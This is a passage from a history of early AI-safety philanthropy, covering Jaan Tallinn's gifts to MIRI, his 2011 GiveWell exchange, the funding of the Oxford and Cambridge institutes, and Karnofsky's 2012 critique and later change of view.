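After the first $5,000, Tallinn's documented gifts to the institute were all contributions to matching funds. He and Evans backed the winter 2010–11 drive, when MIRI described Evans as a long-time donor and Tallinn as a more recent one. MIRI's *summer challenge* (2012) lists him among the backers of a $150,000 match. Donors met it in full, and MIRI announced the $300,000 total that August. He was one of four backers again in summer 2013.

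None of these announcements lists how much each backer paid, so the last column of the table shows what Tallinn would have given if the backers had split each match equally.

| Date | Tallinn's gift | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | $5,000 | – |
| Winter 2010–11 | Part of $125,000, with Evans | $62,500 |
| Summer 2012 | Part of $150,000, with Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev and possibly others | At most $50,000 |
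| Summer 2013 | Part of $200,000, with Merritt, Schwall and Andreev | $50,000 |

On that assumption, Tallinn gave at most $167,500 by the end of 2013, less than Thiel gave in the year to February 2011. The real figure could be much higher, since Tallinn was probably richer than most of the other backers. An undated author note, HuffPost UK's *jaan tallinn*, puts his gifts to MIRI at $364,000. The note mentions the Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014, so it was written that year or later. If its figure was up to date, he had given MIRI at most $364,000 by the end of 2013.

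Tallinn did not back every fundraising drive. He was not among the nineteen backers of the summer 2011 drive, or the eight whom the Singularity Institute listed in a footnote to its December 2012 newsletter as funding that winter's match.

Tallinn's endorsement was useful to the institute even when he was not matching gifts. In the winter of 2011–12, when the institute had no matching money, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* quoted him on the importance of its work. The institute had first used the statement in the Tallinn–Evans drive. In that version, he explained that he gave to a charity in California because he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so it was "worth following them across 10 time zones". The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was two time zones from Estonia, but it divided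 its attention between AI and other dangers.

### What Tallinn told GiveWell

After his February interview with the staff, Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email until 24 June. They edited the transcript of the call together, so it shows positions that Tallinn was prepared to stand by in public (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). According to Timelines, the exchange appeared on GiveWell's mailing list on 18 July.

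Karnofsky first asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he had found that AI developers were not necessarily aware of it. He also valued the Singularity Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas.

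For the future, however, Tallinn wanted tools, which he called "clearly" more valuable than awareness. His example was a "tripwire", an automatic mechanism that would secretly monitor an AI and shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. He also counted the institute's work on decision theory for an AI that can rewrite its own code as a tool. Apart from that work, the institute was not making the tools he wanted. In February, its staff had described their work as theory, academic publishing and winning people over.

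Karnofsky doubted that this team could build such tools, but Tallinn wanted to see them try. He thought the obvious use for more money was to expand the search for answers, but added that "it does seem like they have enough funding for what they're doing now."

The accounts support him, since the institute had ended 2010 with about eight months' spending in reserve. Tallinn's absence from that summer's matching drive fits this view, though he may have had other reasons. By the time he backed the 2013 drive, MIRI was promising to recruit top mathematicians for a Friendly AI research team over several years. This was closer to what he had asked for, although the team was to work on theory rather than tripwires.

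Tallinn judged the staff mostly by talking to them. When Karnofsky said he saw few technical credentials, Tallinn replied that he had programmed for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. This was useful evidence about the staff, but Karnofsky could learn little from it about the research, which Tallinn admitted he did not know well.

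Karnofsky also repeated his suggestion that the institute prove its ability with commercial products. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other use. He said he cared about the final result, and he thought the world needed many more groups, commercial or not, that took safety seriously. He knew of only two to five such groups.

### Could the work help so early?

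Karnofsky mainly objected that the institute's work was too early, comparing it to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of "us dying from an AGI [artificial general intelligence] disaster in double digits". He said that trying a treatment too early was much better than doing nothing for someone with a terminal illness.

In the emails, Karnofsky made the objection more precise by arguing that people would have powerful narrow AIs, each good at one kind of task, before anyone could build an AGI. A "philosopher AI", for example, might quickly reproduce everything the institute had worked out and go much further. He concluded that research useful only once AGI was possible was likely to be wasted.

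Tallinn accepted that this could happen, but said Karnofsky needed to explain plausibly how it would, rather than assume it. He added that most developers of narrow AI he had met were unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew of it had often learned of it through the institute. This was a better argument for spreading awareness than for building tools, because a later, more capable AI might redo the institute's research but could not warn its developers before they built it.

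Tallinn thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that someone would create AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky found that estimate not unreasonable. They disagreed about whether anything the institute did in 2011 would still matter when AGI arrived.

Amodei worried more that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that the steps meant to defuse it would set it off. This is a more serious objection for a donor than Karnofsky's, because it means a gift could do harm and not just be wasted.

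Tallinn responded that human intelligence had already transformed the planet. He found it hard to imagine that an AI as far above humans as humans are above insects would leave the world much as it was. In his view, this put the burden of proof on anyone who said the institute's activities could not be useful. His argument gives a reason to expect danger, but it does not show that the institute's research would reduce it, and it does not answer Amodei's point about the wrong bomb.

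Amodei also suggested that Google or Facebook might soon change how people understood intelligence and make the institute's research irrelevant. Tallinn thought neuroscientists and start-ups were more likely to do this, though Google might be an exception because it was working on AGI. DeepMind, the start-up he invested in, later became part of Google.

Most of the emails dealt with Karnofsky's idea of an AGI that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the results of different actions and show the user the best one, but would not carry it out. He argued that if the first AGI took this form, people would have little need for the institute's research, because well-meaning users could use it safely and greedy ones would ignore advice about Friendliness anyway.

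Tallinn saw several ways this could go wrong. Someone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short program that acted on its recommendations. Its developers would be tempted to have it improve its own code, especially if they had competitors. The system might also seize more computing power to answer a hard question, so even making a prediction could have side effects.

On 24 June Tallinn restated his view that, to dismiss the institute, Karnofsky had to be at least 99 per cent sure that, barring some other disaster, the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. If these three conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7 per cent for the combination to reach 99 per cent. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10 per cent because it required so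 many things at once, and probably less than 1 per cent after considering the other evidence.

Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought it more likely that narrow AI would overtake the institute's work, or that the discussion would look silly in 50 years for reasons nobody could foresee. He also pointed out that anyone can make a prediction look improbable by dividing it into enough conditions, but he thought the claim with too many conditions was that the institute's work would be useful. If that claim depended on five independent conditions, each as likely as not, the chance of all five being met would be about 3 per cent.

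Even 3 per cent might satisfy a donor who thought AI had a double-digit chance of killing everyone. Tallinn gave numbers for the danger, the arrival of AGI and Karnofsky's scenario, but he never estimated how likely the institute was to reduce the risk, or by how much. A donor choosing between the institute and another charity also needs some idea of what an extra $100,000 would achieve. The exchange did not persuade Karnofsky, and the following year GiveWell declined to recommend the institute.

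### Other organisations and AI companies

Tallinn had told Karnofsky that the world needed a variety of research teams and tactics. By 2018, according to Popular Science, he was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one of them would work. He had given MIRI more than $600,000 and the Future of Humanity Institute more than $310,000. He had also helped to found and fund the Cambridge centre in 2012. He usually gave a promising group a small sum at first and increased it if the group lasted and became productive.

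This approach suited Tallinn, who was unsure which research would help. It also meant he relied less on his own judgement of any one team, which was the weakest part of his case to Karnofsky.

Tallinn also had business ties to people around the institute. Michael Vassar left the institute in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company offering personalised medical research, and HuffPost UK lists Tallinn as a co-founder. Tallinn was also an investor in and a director of DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *jaan tallinn*. Kahn describes him as an early backer of OpenAI.

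Tallinn's investments in AI companies are harder to reconcile with his fears about AI than his gifts to several charities. He had complained that developers knew too little about safety, and a director can raise the subject with them in a way an outside critic cannot. But an investor's money also helps a company build more capable AI. If Tallinn was right about the danger, his influence on safety had to outweigh his help to development for the investments to make sense.

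Sometimes he combined the two kinds of support. In 2018 and 2020 he gave Faculty, a London AI company, cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 for work on safety. His investment company owned almost 9 per cent of Faculty. The work dealt with problems in existing AI, such as bias and a lack of transparency. But Tallinn told Kahn that making systems easier to understand could also make smarter-than-human AI safer.

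Tallinn later gave far more. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, about 30 times MIRI's total revenue for 2013.

Looking back in 2018, Tallinn thought the effort had gone very well. People could discuss AI safety in public without being shunned, and the field had much more money and talent. His one major reservation was that nobody knew how much time was left. By then he supported almost only nonprofits, because he thought an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world would have to sacrifice some of one for the other.

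Tallinn became more doubtful about relying on companies to restrain themselves. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Tallinn said the crisis showed that voluntary governance inspired by effective altruism was fragile, and that the world should not count on it to work as intended. The same doubt applies to his own investments, since a director who worries about safety can do little if the rest of the company decides to go ahead.

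## University money at Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also began with one rich person's money. James Martin, an expert on digital technology, was planning to pay for research on the future at the university. Nick Bostrom heard about the plan from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to Oxford's fundraising office. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats, with some caution, a story that Oxford then seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors.

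In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history. The money created the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), which supported a changing set of research institutes. The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, reported that the gift would provide £3 million a year indefinitely.

Bostrom's institute received a small share of this, at first for only three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, puts the school's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That is about £217,000 a year, or 7 per cent of what the school received from Martin.

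### The Oxford institute's funding

Sandberg lists these main sources of money before 2016:

| Source | Amount | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–12 | Founding and general work |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–14 | Long-range technological change |
| One private donor | £225,000 | 2012–14 | Supplement to the same programme |
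| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–16 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | – |

The £760,000 may include the £225,000. The list also leaves out research grants, such as the European Union's funding for ENHANCE, a project on the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008.

The Oxford Martin School has given two dates for the end of its support. Its project page, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015 as the end of the school's funding. Both dates can be right, because the technology programme was formally separate from the institute, although Bostrom directed both and they shared an office.

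In March 2009 Martin pledged $50 million to match new donations to the James Martin 21st Century School, 400 times the sum offered in the Tallinn–Evans drive. The matching challenge drew more than 35 applications from Oxford academics and their donors, according to the school's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010). Other donors matched the full amount. The Oxford institute won its second large grant from the school the following year, but it is unknown how much of that money came from the challenge.

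British universities do not file anything like a Form 990 for each institute, so yearly figures are scarce. In the next table, figures up to 2009 come from the institute's early reports, as quoted by LessWrong readers in replies to Kaj Sotala's post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011). The 2014 figures come from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the institute, and Nick Beckstead, a researcher there, wanted to know what it could do with more money.

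| Period | Budget | Paid researchers, including Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to November 2006 | £203,665 | Up to 4 |
| November 2006 to November 2007 | £263,113 | About 4 |
| October 2008 to September 2009 | About £462,000 | 2 or 3 |
| November 2012 | – | 7 |
| Year to April 2014 | About £700,000 | 9 |

In 2008–09 about half the Oxford institute's budget came from donations, which totalled £230,987. One unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308 of that, or about 35 per cent of the budget. Thiel provided a similar share of the Singularity Institute's income in the year to February 2011, though the Oxford institute also had the backing of an endowed school. By 2014 more than 80 per cent of the Oxford institute's money came from academic and industry funders.

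### How much of the money went to AI

On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute described its subject as how technology might change human beings and the human condition. In practice, its early work concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement, but also covered catastrophic risks and methods for thinking about very uncertain questions. Staff had discussed the danger from AI for years, but Sandberg says it was not yet central to their academic research.

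The achievements the Oxford institute highlighted for 2008 to 2010 support this. Two of the three books were editions of *Human Enhancement*. Two of the three events were about cognitive enhancement (improving memory, attention and other mental abilities), and the third was about governance.

AI became a main subject at the Oxford institute almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. The institute held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011. It hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

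Nobody worked on AI full time in 2008–09, so a reasonable guess is that it made up a tenth of the work. That comes to about £46,000 ($71,000). The Singularity Institute's revenue for 2009 was almost nine times as much, though much of that also went to other things.

For the year to April 2014, a share of a third to a half is more plausible. Three of the nine researchers (Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey) worked mainly on AI, and several colleagues spent part of their time on it. The share can hardly have been much higher. If Amlin paid its £0.9 million in equal yearly instalments, about 43 per cent of the budget was for research on whether insurers were endangering the whole industry by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls this useful but "not a natural fit". The technology programme also paid for Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47 per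 cent of jobs, which concerns AI but not the risk of it destroying humanity.

On this estimate, the Oxford institute was spending £233,000 to £350,000 a year (about $390,000 to $580,000) on AI risk by early 2014. MIRI spent $702,093 on all its activities in 2013. Counting the whole Oxford budget as AI risk spending overstates that spending about tenfold for 2008–09 and two- or threefold for 2013–14.

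### Papers against readers

Sotala wrote the 2011 comparison to decide which organisation made better use of donations. It compares their concrete results from 2008 to 2010 and leaves out fundraising and hiring.

| | Oxford institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations of the articles or papers by September 2011 | 59 | 1 |
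| Lectures and presentations | 95 | Far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 from January 2009 | Far fewer |
| Writing and discussion online | – | Yudkowsky's essays (about a million words), LessWrong (over a million visitors) |
| Main events | 3 workshops and symposia | 3 Singularity Summits |

Sotala found Oxford's record "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI. The citations are weaker evidence for Oxford than they look, because one article on cognitive enhancement, online in draft since 2006, accounted for 39 of the 59. The other 21 articles averaged about one citation each.

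Oxford had somewhat more money, but not enough to explain the difference. Sotala put the Singularity Institute's revenue at $426,000 for 2008 and $628,000 for 2009. If each year's revenue is spread evenly over its months, the total for October 2008 to September 2009 is about $578,000, compared with about $711,000 for Oxford. The two had similar numbers of paid staff.

The replies were mostly about what should count. One reader objected that several of the Oxford researchers did not work on existential risk, so their citations were irrelevant to a donor who cared about it. Another said the Singularity Institute's 27 visiting fellows should not count because they were an input and could all have done nothing. A third pointed out that the Summits spread a message to the public, which academic workshops are not meant to do. A recent Summit had drawn almost a thousand people, many of them investors,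 scientists and entrepreneurs.

A member of the Singularity Institute's staff called the two organisations complementary, because Oxford could lend the subject credibility and publish with a university press, while the Singularity Institute could attract new people with "weird things" such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. This was broadly right, and it helps explain how each organisation kept its funding. The Oxford institute produced the papers that a university funder wanted. Yudkowsky's essays earned no citations, but according to MIRI's later survey, they had brought in most of its larger donors.

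### Terms, costs and freedom

Academic funding came in grants that lasted a few years. In April 2014 the Oxford institute's two large projects had 16 and 24 months left, and it had no guaranteed grants after that. It held about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, enough for seven weeks of spending. MIRI started the year with enough savings for 23 months. The two were about equally secure, but MIRI could spend most of its savings as it liked, while Oxford's grants were for particular projects.

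According to John Maxwell's *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012), in November 2012 the institute was paying Armstrong and Sandberg from unassigned money until it could find grants for them. Around the same time, it advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford only one.

Employing a researcher at Oxford in 2014 cost about £55,000 a year for salary, pension, insurance, rent and other essentials, including an £8,000 charge for the university's infrastructure. Travel, conferences and a share of the administrators' time raised this to £77,000. That figure is credible, because £700,000 divided among nine researchers is just under £78,000. Research councils, which distribute public money, required a much higher rate that covered the university's full costs. Oxford could usually waive that rate for posts funded by philanthropists, so the same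 amount of money paid for more research if it came from a donor rather than a research council.

In 2011 one reader added up the Oxford salaries, got about £180,000 and asked where the other £280,000 of the budget had gone. Others suggested it had gone on university charges, rent, pensions, travel and conferences. The Singularity Institute was cheaper. It paid Anna Salamon $36,000 in early 2011, when a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford cost about $100,000 a year, a figure that covered much more than salary.

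Academic funders also influenced what people worked on. Sandberg remembers researchers taking on less relevant topics in the early years "just to pay the bills", and quotes a colleague who complained that a shortage of private money forced them to seek academic grants. The colleague feared that donors would then see the less relevant papers and decide not to give. Armstrong told LessWrong readers in 2012 that less restricted funding would let staff stop "slavishly following" the terms of their grants and probably do more work on AI risk.

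By 2014 only Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. Alexander Tamas, a wealthy private donor, paid for Dewey's post, which was the clearest example of an AI safety post at Oxford. Yudkowsky's fellowship had similarly depended on one wealthy person in 2002.

Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which affected whom it could hire. Donors in California did not have to satisfy such panels. More than 170 people applied for one of the institute's research fellowships in 2010, a pool of applicants the Singularity Institute could not have attracted. The panel chose Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind whose papers included one on a puzzle about perception that John Locke had discussed. He left after about a year.

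Unlike MIRI, the Oxford institute had long competed for research grants, but ordinary donors could find it hard to give money to a university. One American on LessWrong learned that gifts had to go through a separate organisation, with a written request to pass them on. This person doubted that the money would arrive and kept to an existing donation plan.

The university's control mattered most after 2013. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and much of an Open Philanthropy grant of up to £13.3 million went unspent. The institute closed in April 2024, although its last large donor was willing to fund it.

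### Seed money at Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in 2012. It carried the university's name before it had money for research. The hope, according to the university's announcement, was to give existential risks "prominence and academic respectability".

Popular Science reports that Tallinn initially gave close to $200,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was also managing the Cambridge centre, told Beckstead that Tallinn had given £60,000, or about $100,000. The lower figure is more reliable for the seed money because it came from the person spending it, and only two years later. The higher figure may include later gifts. By April 2014 the centre had received another £24,000 and a promise of £50,000 a year for about three years, from sources Beckstead does not name.

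The £60,000 paid for travel, workshops, a website, a little administrative help and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. At Oxford's rates, it would not have covered one researcher for a year with travel and support. The founders, who all had other full-time jobs, advised policymakers, gave public lectures and recruited prominent advisers. Rees was also organising two workshops for senior scientists and officials. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2013) described the centre in September 2013 as still in development, with a board and one employee.

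By April 2014 the centre had not started any research programmes. The European Research Council had turned down, apparently by a narrow margin, a proposal costing around £5 million for a full-time director and eight or nine postdoctoral researchers. The centre had been promised £50,000 a year, but it needed another £20,000 a year to employ even one postdoctoral researcher.

Small gifts could still help the centre get larger ones. One interested foundation usually paid half the cost of a project, so the centre could use donors' money for the other half. It was also preparing an application to a major foundation for £1.5 million, enough to employ a director, four researchers and a half-time administrator for three years. It expected an answer in November 2014, two years after the founders announced the centre.

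## GiveWell's refusal in 2012 and the arrival of foundations

The Cambridge centre was applying to funders whose staff would compare it with other projects. The first to scrutinize the Singularity Institute in this way was GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Karnofsky began hearing about AI risk that year from a circle that included Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls finding the subject fascinating but feeling unqualified to judge it. He looked instead for experts who endorsed the institute and found very few. He took this as a sign that experts had good arguments against it, even if he did not know them.

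### From the blog post to the interview

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that the risks from AI deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He argued in the comments that most arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the project, the staff or the facts. He had more confidence in projects whose leaders expected visible results fairly soon, because they would find out if they were wrong.

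When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they were not asking for GiveWell's help and told him they had no immediate plans for more funding. They could think of some uses for it, such as Vassar's panel of scientists, better living and working space, and a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. The Friendly AI project, which might cost several million dollars a year, was still far off.

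Karnofsky concluded that there was no case yet for sending the institute new donors. For existing donors, he considered two ratings used by stock-market analysts, "hold", meaning that they should continue but others should not start, and "sell", meaning that nobody should give. He did not choose between them in the interview, but said he was far from convinced that the institute had the right team or approach.

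In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote under his old blog post that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more funding, but had shown no interest in explaining how. This is a serious gap for an evaluator, because even a good charity is a poor choice for new donors if it has no use for their money.

By then GiveWell had set up GiveWell Labs, a programme that could consider any giving opportunity, so the institute was no longer outside its scope. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. GiveWell supported the decision, but the arguments were his own.

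He now thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, though he did not say that it should have no funding at all. He thought this partly because he believed its plans for Friendly AI could carry a higher risk of catastrophe than the Google Maps kind of AI he had discussed with Tallinn. His other reasons applied even to donors who disagreed with him about that.

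### Doubts about competence

GiveWell normally looked for charities that repeated activities known to work. The institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to his impression of its staff. He warned donors not to judge its chances by the organisations they had heard of, since those tend to be the effective ones.

As in 2011, Karnofsky thought the institute had too few impressive supporters. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. Karnofsky guessed that they might be supporting the Summit, or ambitious technology, rather than the theory of Friendly AI. This was a good guess about Thiel, judging by Thiel's later account of what he had thought he was funding.

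Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of the post and agreed with many of the criticisms, especially those of the institute's past management. He answered at length that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them. He rejected Karnofsky's suggestion that it prove itself with commercial products, which he thought would distract it from its main work.

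Karnofsky also complained that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness, including LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. Muehlhauser replied that until very recently there had been too little money and interest to form a research team. He thought a team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had concentrated on building a movement that could provide both.

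This is compatible with what staff said in 2011, but it is an awkward appeal for money. If serious research could start only at several million dollars a year, an extra $1,000 in 2012 mostly paid for more outreach. A donor had to believe the outreach would eventually attract the millions needed for research.

The theft of 2009 worried Karnofsky too. He compared the loss with the institute's $541,080 budget for that year (it was 22 per cent) and called it a major failure of hiring or financial controls. Muehlhauser disclosed that two former employees had taken the money. In 2012 the institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay all of it, but it had recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked its accounts regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a board member. Timelines credits Amy Willey, who was an intern in November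 2009 and joined the staff the next month, with discovering the theft.

A reader commenting on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* had a friend studying accounting who would never give to a charity without an outside audit. The institute answered that its books were not yet in good enough order for an audit, and that donors could earmark gifts to pay for one. Another reader knew of a charity that had suffered a larger theft than the institute's and told nobody. Someone involved in the board's decision to report the theft said the board had expected donors to punish the institute for it, but felt that it owed them honesty.

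The institute's leaders disagreed about the role of money in its recent improvements. Muehlhauser wrote that most of his changes cost little and that he had made them by reading standard advice and asking experienced people. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had asked for their advice before.

Yudkowsky argued that donors still deserved some of the credit. He had known he could not run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would do it had not succeeded. Steady funding had kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser, and let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. This is a fair defence of the donors' patience, but the same money had let the institute go for years without learning basic management.

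### A tiny chance of a vast benefit

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of "Pascal's mugging", a term that came from the institute. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an enormous benefit in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can always name a benefit large enough to outweigh the doubt. Anyone who decides by multiplying the benefit by its probability will hand over the money.

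In the comments on the 2010 post, Karnofsky said he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he objected to acting on a probability that nobody could estimate, merely because people find it hard to assign a vague idea a low enough number.

Nick Beckstead, who later worked at the Oxford institute, answered with a comparison to voting. In some American states, he said, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people would call voting a mugging. He then applied the same odds to existential risk:

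- Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive.
- A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut is worth seven expected lives.
- It lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do this much, but said he could not show it. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, since millions of other people vote while few were working on existential risk. He did not think donors needed an exact probability, as long as they were confident it was above some minimum.

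Karnofsky could not set a minimum for the institute's chance of success, but he accepted that someone confident it exceeded 0.01 per cent would reach a different conclusion. The disagreement was therefore less about the arithmetic than about whether anyone had good grounds for estimating that chance.

The institute did not defend the argument its supporters were making. In 2011 staff told Karnofsky that others might use it on the institute's behalf, but they did not use it themselves. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the institute thought its chance of making a large difference was more than tiny.

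Karnofsky put the chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless or unimportant at over 90 per cent, leaving up to a 10 per cent chance that it would matter. His refusal therefore depended heavily on his doubts about the team and his fear that its approach could do harm.

### What withholding money was meant to achieve

Karnofsky did not think donors should support an organisation just because it was the only one working on their cause. He suggested that people who wanted to reduce existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that gives donors an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. One person could set up such a fund for several donors and put "existential risk" in its name. The institute and any future competitors would then know that money was available if they could earn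 it.

He hoped his post would lead to one of three results, or a mixture of them. The institute might persuade him, in which case he would probably try to raise money for it. It might accept his criticisms and become more effective within a few years. Or it might fail to change and lose donors, whose money could go to other causes.

Muehlhauser thought the second result was already partly true. He agreed that the institute should close and hand over its donors and best people if someone started a more effective group that was just as flexible. But he thought it would be easier to reform an organisation that already had donors, staff and experience than to build another, and that withholding money would slow the reforms. He also pointed out that the charity running a donor-advised fund has no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes, though it usually does.

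One reader asked Karnofsky how likely a better organisation was to appear within five or ten years if most of the institute's donors moved their money into such funds. This is the weak point of his proposal, because donors can give their savings to a new group only if someone founds it, and in 2012 very few people were able and willing to start one.

Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Muehlhauser designated three pieces totaling 13,940 words. Karnofsky thanked the institute for its thoughtful response but did not change his conclusion. He said that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive its team needed to be.

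### Donations after the refusal

Donors did not visibly withhold their money. ProPublica's figures show that contributions rose by 51 per cent in 2012. The summer matching drive, which ended less than three months after Karnofsky's post, reached its target. One donor to that drive reported giving twice as much as in earlier drives, partly because the institute had responded well to the criticism.

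Others moved in the opposite direction. In the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one reader who had often heard on the site that the institute was a good place to donate found the critique very persuasive. Another thought that everyone, even people who shared the institute's goals, should already have known it was a bad place to donate. LessWrong users gave Karnofsky's post 329 points and Muehlhauser's reply 69, so evidently many of them valued the criticism, whether or not they stopped giving.

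The rise in donations does not prove that the post had no effect. Donations might have grown more without it, and part of the increase may have been for rationality training, since the Center for Applied Rationality still shared the institute's accounts. A few large backers also mattered much more than the average reader. Tallinn had heard Karnofsky's main objections in 2011 and still helped fund the summer 2012 match.

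Karnofsky was still sceptical in October 2013, when he called a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt also attended. According to the transcript MIRI (2014) published, Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was, although he did not really know what it was doing or why.

### Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency

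MIRI's largest donation of the period came from Jed McCaleb. Before creating Ripple, he had founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and sold it in 2011. In late 2013 Muehlhauser decided that MIRI should accept XRP and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb answered that he had already been thinking of giving MIRI some. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that he had not known McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research.

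The gift became public in January 2014. $500,000 would have bought 25 million XRP at the price of about $0.02 that CoinDesk quoted. MIRI could not easily spend that much of a thinly traded currency, so it planned to convert some into dollars and bitcoin, sell some to supporters and keep a large part as an investment. It intended to use the money to help hire full-time mathematicians to work on the theory of Friendly AI.

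### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky says his view changed between 2012 and 2015. The change began when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments. He then got the impression that most were uninterested, or feared that colleagues would not take them seriously if they discussed the subject.

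GiveWell opened a preliminary investigation of AI risk in January 2014. Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year. When he skimmed it before publication, he thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that making an AI's goals match human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he read used his own argument about AI that works like Google Maps.

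The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation working on threats to humanity, held a conference on AI at the start of 2015. Reports from the conference convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that it was not clear that anyone had thought more about these problems than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

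Progress in AI also weakened his technical objection. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, seemed to make it easier to build an AI that acts than one that only advises. Deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, made it harder to see how a system reached its answers. MIRI had also improved its operations, which partly addressed his complaints that it lacked focus.

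MIRI's improvement was one of the lesser reasons Karnofsky listed for changing his view of AI risk. MIRI had not produced the patents or commercial products he had asked for in 2011. The main change was in how he interpreted the experts' silence, and a book written at Oxford did more to change that than anything MIRI published. MIRI's donors had been right to back an important idea before experts took it up, but Karnofsky's new view did not imply that their money had paid for good research.

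### Musk's gift and the first grants

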